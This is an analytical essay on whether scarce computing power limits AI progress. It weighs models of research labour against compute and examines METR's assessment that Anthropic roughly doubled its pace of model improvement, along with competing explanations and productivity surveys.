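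Their calculation should make forecasters more careful about the 2030s, but the exact delays depend on a spending plan that is now over a year old and on the assumption that compute limits algorithmic progress. Kwa and colleagues expected a milder effect, with companies partly making up for scarce compute by investing more in algorithms. Several forecasters have already allowed for a slowdown. The AI Futures Model assumes that compute will grow more slowly than it has recently, so adding four more years to Lifland's dates for hardware would count much of the same delay twice.

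## Can better software make up for scarce computing power?

Slower growth in compute can delay forecast AI milestones about twice as long if algorithmic progress slows too. The effect of a chip shortage therefore depends on whether researchers can keep finding better methods with the chips they already have.

AI makes this question harder to answer because it can do far more work than a company could hire people to do, but it doesn't provide extra chips for testing the new ideas.

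### Ten times the labour on the same chips

One common way to model research multiplies its two inputs. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses the formula

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45,

where compute means experiment compute. With ten times the labour and the same chips, progress is 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast. Each further increase in labour helps less, but there is no ceiling.

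A more pessimistic model treats labour and compute as strong complements, so that neither is much use without more of the other. With equal weights, it takes their harmonic mean:

progress = 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute).

A project might take a month of thinking and a month of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes 1.1 months instead of two, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Even instant thinking would leave the month of waiting, so the speedup can't exceed 2 times. This is Amdahl's law with half of the work still done at its original speed.

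The AI Futures Model falls between the two. The table uses its value of r, −0.155, and gives labour and compute equal weight.

| Labour, with the same chips | Greenblatt's formula | AI Futures Model's r | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 6.7 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 87 | 2 |

The models give nearly the same results when labour doubles and vastly different results when it grows 100-fold. Until recently, AI had at most doubled researchers' output, so experience could provide little evidence about which model is right. Forecasts of a fast takeoff depend on the bottom two rows.

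Even without a ceiling on research effort, progress on fixed chips can slow down. Suppose doubling algorithmic efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware. Under Greenblatt's formula, research effort rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. But ideas also get harder to find. Research keeps speeding up if each doubling of efficiency makes the next one 1.3 times as hard, but slows down if it makes the next one 1.7 times as hard. With the harmonic mean, effort can never more than double, so the growing difficulty always slows research eventually, unless the AIs also get better at choosing experiments.

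### What companies' spending reveals

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour replaces compute in *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research* (2025). Using data on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how the companies changed their mix of researchers and chips as the relative prices of the two changed.

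The elasticity of substitution measures how much companies change their mix of compute and researchers when relative prices change. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to researchers, a company with an elasticity of 0 keeps the same amount of compute per researcher. With an elasticity of 1, as in Greenblatt's formula, it doubles that amount. An elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling on what labour can achieve with fixed compute. The harmonic mean has an elasticity of 0.5, and the AI Futures Model's value is about 0.87.

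Whitfill and Wu's estimate of how easily labour can replace chips depended heavily on how they measured compute. Measuring it in operations gave an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, which would make labour an excellent replacement for chips. The elasticity fell close to zero when they instead measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at the size of the leading models of the day, which would make extra labour almost useless without more chips.

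The same history can support both answers because the leading models kept growing. Suppose a company's research compute per employee rises 100-fold, but the largest models also need 100 times as much compute to train. Each researcher can then use 100 times as many operations but can run only as many full-size experiments as before. Spending data can't show which measure is right, because that depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Data from four companies over ten years would be weak evidence even without this problem.

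There is some reason to doubt the more pessimistic answer. OpenAI's compute and the largest training runs both grew about fourfold a year, so OpenAI probably couldn't run many more full-size experiments per researcher than before. Algorithms still improved quickly, which suggests that researchers also learn from smaller experiments.

Tom Davidson, who had added AI research to Cotra's forecasting method, gave a broader reply in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He argued that economists estimate substitution from fairly small changes in the mix of labour and capital, so their estimates are a poor guide to a world with vastly more researchers. Those researchers would also be smarter, he said, and could look for methods that need less compute, such as running smaller experiments or improving models after their main training. He expected compute to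 become a serious bottleneck only late in a takeoff.

He is right that extrapolating from small changes in the mix doesn't reveal how strong the bottleneck will be, but it doesn't show that the bottleneck will be weak either. Better evidence would come from a company whose researchers had already received a very large boost from AI.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR looked for that evidence at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

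METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. The public evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the result depends on how METR analysed the index.

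| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look steeper. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

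The main estimate depends heavily on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI means recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models make that argument harder to believe.

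Anthropic had reached a similar figure. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

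The factor of 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress, compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

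METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, METR reported that AI couldn't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" there.

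Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR wrote that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it.

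METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free tokens. One team member had turned down a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's independence and judgement to an unusual degree. The assessment is still much better evidence than earlier surveys, because METR saw internal measurements of the models rather than only asking employees how productive they felt.

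### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

Suppose training compute and algorithms each normally contribute half of the growth in effective compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total growth, because their contribution has to rise from 0.5 units to 1.5. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens this to a range of 2 to 3 times, since nobody knows exactly how large the speed-up is or how much of it comes from AI.

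Labour is also only one input to better algorithms. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important and multiply together, so progress is proportional to the square root of labour if experiment compute stays fixed. On that assumption, algorithms would need about 4 to 9 times as much labour to improve 2 to 3 times as fast.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose a company normally has to double its research effort every year to keep progress steady. If progress doubles in speed, the company uses up a year's worth of easy ideas in six months, so it has to double its effort every six months. After a year, it needs four times its original effort instead of two, and AI has to supply the difference. Because Anthropic's acceleration had already lasted several months, Cotra raised the estimate to roughly tenfold, but warned that it could be substantially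 higher or lower.

A tenfold speed-up means that each researcher does everything, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues, ten times as fast. This differs from having ten times as many people, who would duplicate each other's work and need managing. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring, however many people it added.

Cotra's figure is surprisingly close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's employees report for themselves. The harmonic mean gives a very different result, because under it even unlimited labour only doubles the rate at which algorithms improve with a given amount of experiment compute, and Cotra's calculation may require that rate to triple. So if METR is right about the pace, either labour replaces compute more easily than the harmonic mean allows, or Anthropic's researchers also had more compute for experiments than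 the old trend would have given them.

### Who paid for the experiments

Tadepalli argues that AI companies did have more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the faster progress, but Tadepalli noticed that it hadn't ruled out faster growth in experiment compute. In Greenblatt's model, doubling a company's experiment compute relative to the trend makes its overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI makes nobody more productive.

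Anthropic has probably also expanded its experiments. When researchers can write code for ten ideas in the time they used to need for one, the company gains more from each additional chip it gives them. One employee METR interviewed described being able to "spam 10 ideas" to see which worked, and another reported being limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by code.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, quantified this. Under Greenblatt's formula, if each extra unit of compute costs the same as the last, a company that wants the most progress for its money should increase experiment compute by the same factor as AI increases labour. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and the company quadruples its experiment compute, the extra labour multiplies the rate of progress by 4^0.55, or 2.1, and the extra compute multiplies it by 4^0.45,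 or 1.9, for a fourfold increase in total.

On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applied this split to the 80% that METR had attributed to AI, which gives 44% for AI's effect on researchers and 36% for additional experiment compute. The other 20% is unexplained.

The weakest assumption is that the price of compute stays constant. Anthropic was short of chips in 2026, and any it gave to researchers had to be bought or taken from customers or training runs. If compute gets more expensive as a company uses more of it, the company should expand its experiments less, and AI accounts for a larger share of the combined gain. According to Tadepalli, that share would reach 80% only if the cost of an additional unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of experiment compute. In that case, making researchers ten times as productive would justify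 only about twice as much experiment compute.

A price rise that steep seems unlikely for a company with normal access to chips, but much less unlikely in a shortage. Anthropic's deal to rent Colossus 1 suggests that the company could get more compute, but only at a high price. Tadepalli also thinks it implausible that Anthropic was too slow to adjust its compute allocation, since that allocation is one of the most important decisions an AI company makes.

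The disagreement may be partly about words. METR could have credited AI with the extra experiments, since Anthropic would have had little use for them without AI to write the code. Tadepalli considers this the most charitable reading. It is a sensible way to explain why progress sped up, but it doesn't show what would happen if chips ran short. On Tadepalli's split, a company that couldn't expand its experiments faster than before would lose about a third of its acceleration, progressing very roughly 1.6 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast.

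Tadepalli inferred the growth in Anthropic's experiment compute from the company's incentives rather than measuring it. METR may have seen the real numbers, and Anthropic could settle much of the argument by publishing them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their compute and how much of their research AI performs, and it includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Outsiders would need several years of allocation figures, starting before the acceleration, to separate AI's effect from that of extra chips.

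### Twelve times as productive, or 1.3

The other way to test Cotra's tenfold estimate is to measure how much AI helps individual researchers. Anthropic's figure of 12 comes from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, in which employees chose an emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing.

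Greenblatt doubted even the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in April. He argued in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that, for the claim to be true, Anthropic's AI would have to be as valuable to the company as having every technical employee work at four times normal speed, including in meetings, without AI. He thought this very unlikely, and wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if he believed it. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected AI to speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, so METR's estimate was far above his forecast.

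Tadepalli applied a similar test to a sevenfold uplift, the figure he had used in his earlier explanation of METR's results. Under Greenblatt's formula, a company with that much uplift could lose 91% of its experiment compute and still do as much research as it would without AI. Alternatively, it could lose 98% of its researchers, if doubling the number of researchers increases their combined output only about 1.4-fold. Tadepalli suspects few people at Anthropic would accept either trade.

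OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute or staff they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli reports that the median answers were 30% of compute or 40% of staff. Under the same assumptions, both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3.

| What a researcher would give up for AI | Implied labour uplift |
|---|---|
| 30% of compute | 1.34 |
| 40% of staff | 1.29 |
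| 91% of compute | 7 |
| 98% of staff | 7 |

The first two rows agree closely, which is encouraging because the researchers were valuing quite different things. Asking about trades also avoids a problem with asking for multiples. Tadepalli points out that someone who reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to claim the equivalent 1,100% increase.

However, OpenAI's question compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made a researcher twice as productive, a further factor of 1.3 would bring the total to 2.6. So the survey is good evidence against a sudden, enormous gain from the latest models at OpenAI, but it doesn't show that AI's total effect there is a factor of only 1.3. Anthropic's researchers may also use AI differently. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than the survey implies, but not by a lot.

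METR has tried several ways to get a more reliable number. One was a survey published in May (METR, 2026), which asked about speed and value separately because people may use AI to speed up work that isn't worth much. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027.

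Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the real productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026) argued that the figure still implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. As a rough illustration, if a researcher's output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, with everything else unchanged, eight times the code would double that output. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions.

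METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a controlled experiment instead of self-reports. It gave people eight hours of working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, and randomly assigned them Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody had to give up AI, a requirement that had spoiled METR's second developer trial.

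This pilot had one task with a clear measure of success. We can't tell from it how much either model helps compared with working alone. But the task is directly relevant to hardware limits, since a script that runs twice as fast needs half as many chip-hours.

These methods mostly point to an uplift of between 1.3 and 3 times, depending on the comparison, and none comes close to confirming a tenfold uplift. METR's index suggests that something at Anthropic has roughly doubled progress. Under Greenblatt's formula, these uplift estimates are consistent with that doubling only if additional compute or another cause contributed.

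### A late start with reinforcement learning

The blogger nostalgebraist has suggested another cause, that Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning later than its competitors. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. It works best on tasks a computer can check, which are also the tasks in most benchmarks.

A company that has spent very little on reinforcement learning can increase that spending tenfold without making its total training bill much larger. If it uses 2% of its training compute this way, a tenfold increase would add only 18% to the total, and its benchmark scores might rise sharply. Its progress would seem to accelerate compared with its own past, although it had only adopted a method that other companies were already using.

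This would also help explain why METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers. If those developers had made their jump before October 2025, their earlier progress would look faster and their later acceleration smaller. It also fits METR's finding that total training compute hadn't started growing faster.

But METR knew more about this than outsiders do. According to its description, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic shared data that included metrics on reinforcement learning and the training compute used in each area. After seeing them, METR still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, though it accepted that other causes contributed in late 2025. A late start should also produce only a temporary burst of progress, so nostalgebraist's explanation will become much less convincing if Anthropic keeps improving at double the old pace through 2027.

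Google DeepMind's recovery gave Tadepalli another reason to doubt that AI's help with research is the main driver of progress. Many observers, including him, had stopped counting it among the leaders because they expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's better internal models to keep those companies ahead. Then Google's Gemini 4 models did very well on benchmarks. If AI's help with research were the main driver, a company with weaker AI should have fallen further behind. Google also has an enormous supply of its own chips, so its recovery fits the view that compute is still very important. But nobody outside Google knows how good its internal models were, and one company catching up is weak evidence either way.

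### The same score for less

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, achieving 75% accuracy on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

Chips account for only a small part of this fall in prices. They become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so if prices tracked costs exactly, other factors would have to provide about a tenfold improvement. The most likely sources are better algorithms, better training data and more efficient ways of running models. Prices may also have fallen partly because companies accepted lower profits to win customers.

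If the compute needed to do the same work falls tenfold each year, a company is well placed to cope with a chip shortage. It can serve its customers with smaller models and give the chips it saves to researchers. But the estimate covers the cost of running models that match an earlier level of ability, not the cost of building one more capable than any available. Companies often train a small model partly on the answers of a large, expensive one, so part of the saving may depend on someone having already paid for the large one.

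Software's contribution to new abilities is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that estimates of it rely on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of those assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. It also suggests that most of the progress people credit to algorithms might come from better data.

It also finds that much of the measured gain may come from a few changes that save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. This finding is more troubling for anyone who expects software to replace hardware. Suppose a new design saves 10% of the compute for a small model but 90% for a very large one. As companies built larger models, they would appear to make great progress in algorithms, even if nobody invented anything new. If a chip shortage stopped training runs from growing, that part of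 software progress would stop as well. Small experiments would also be a poor way to discover such changes, which supports Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic way of counting compute.

### Laboratories with fewer chips

Chinese companies are a natural comparison because American export controls and limited domestic production leave them with far less compute. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Comparing two data centres doesn't measure the gap between the countries, and Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, but the difference is very large. Even so, the best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones.

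A 14-fold difference in compute equals nearly two years of growth at fourfold a year. If compute alone determined ability, Chinese models trained with that disadvantage would be about two years behind. Something other than compute must be making up much of the difference.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three things a company with little compute can do: develop better algorithms and data faster than its richer competitors, reproduce methods they have discovered, or train on text their models generate. Only the first would let it overtake the leaders, while the other two mainly help it catch up.

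Epoch AI adds that this closes the gap only if it gives more help to the company with less compute. If a new method makes everyone's compute twice as useful, a company with ten times as many chips still has ten times as much effective compute. Copying does favour the follower, which can skip the leader's failed experiments and has to repeat only those that worked.

Copying is therefore a plausible alternative to the idea that Chinese researchers have made up for scarce chips with better methods. Both are probably happening, since companies such as DeepSeek have published efficient methods that others then adopted. But the short delay mainly shows that a company can match an existing level of ability with much less compute than the first company to reach it used. The leading companies have nobody to copy. If a shortage slowed their experiments, their followers would soon run out of new methods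 to borrow.
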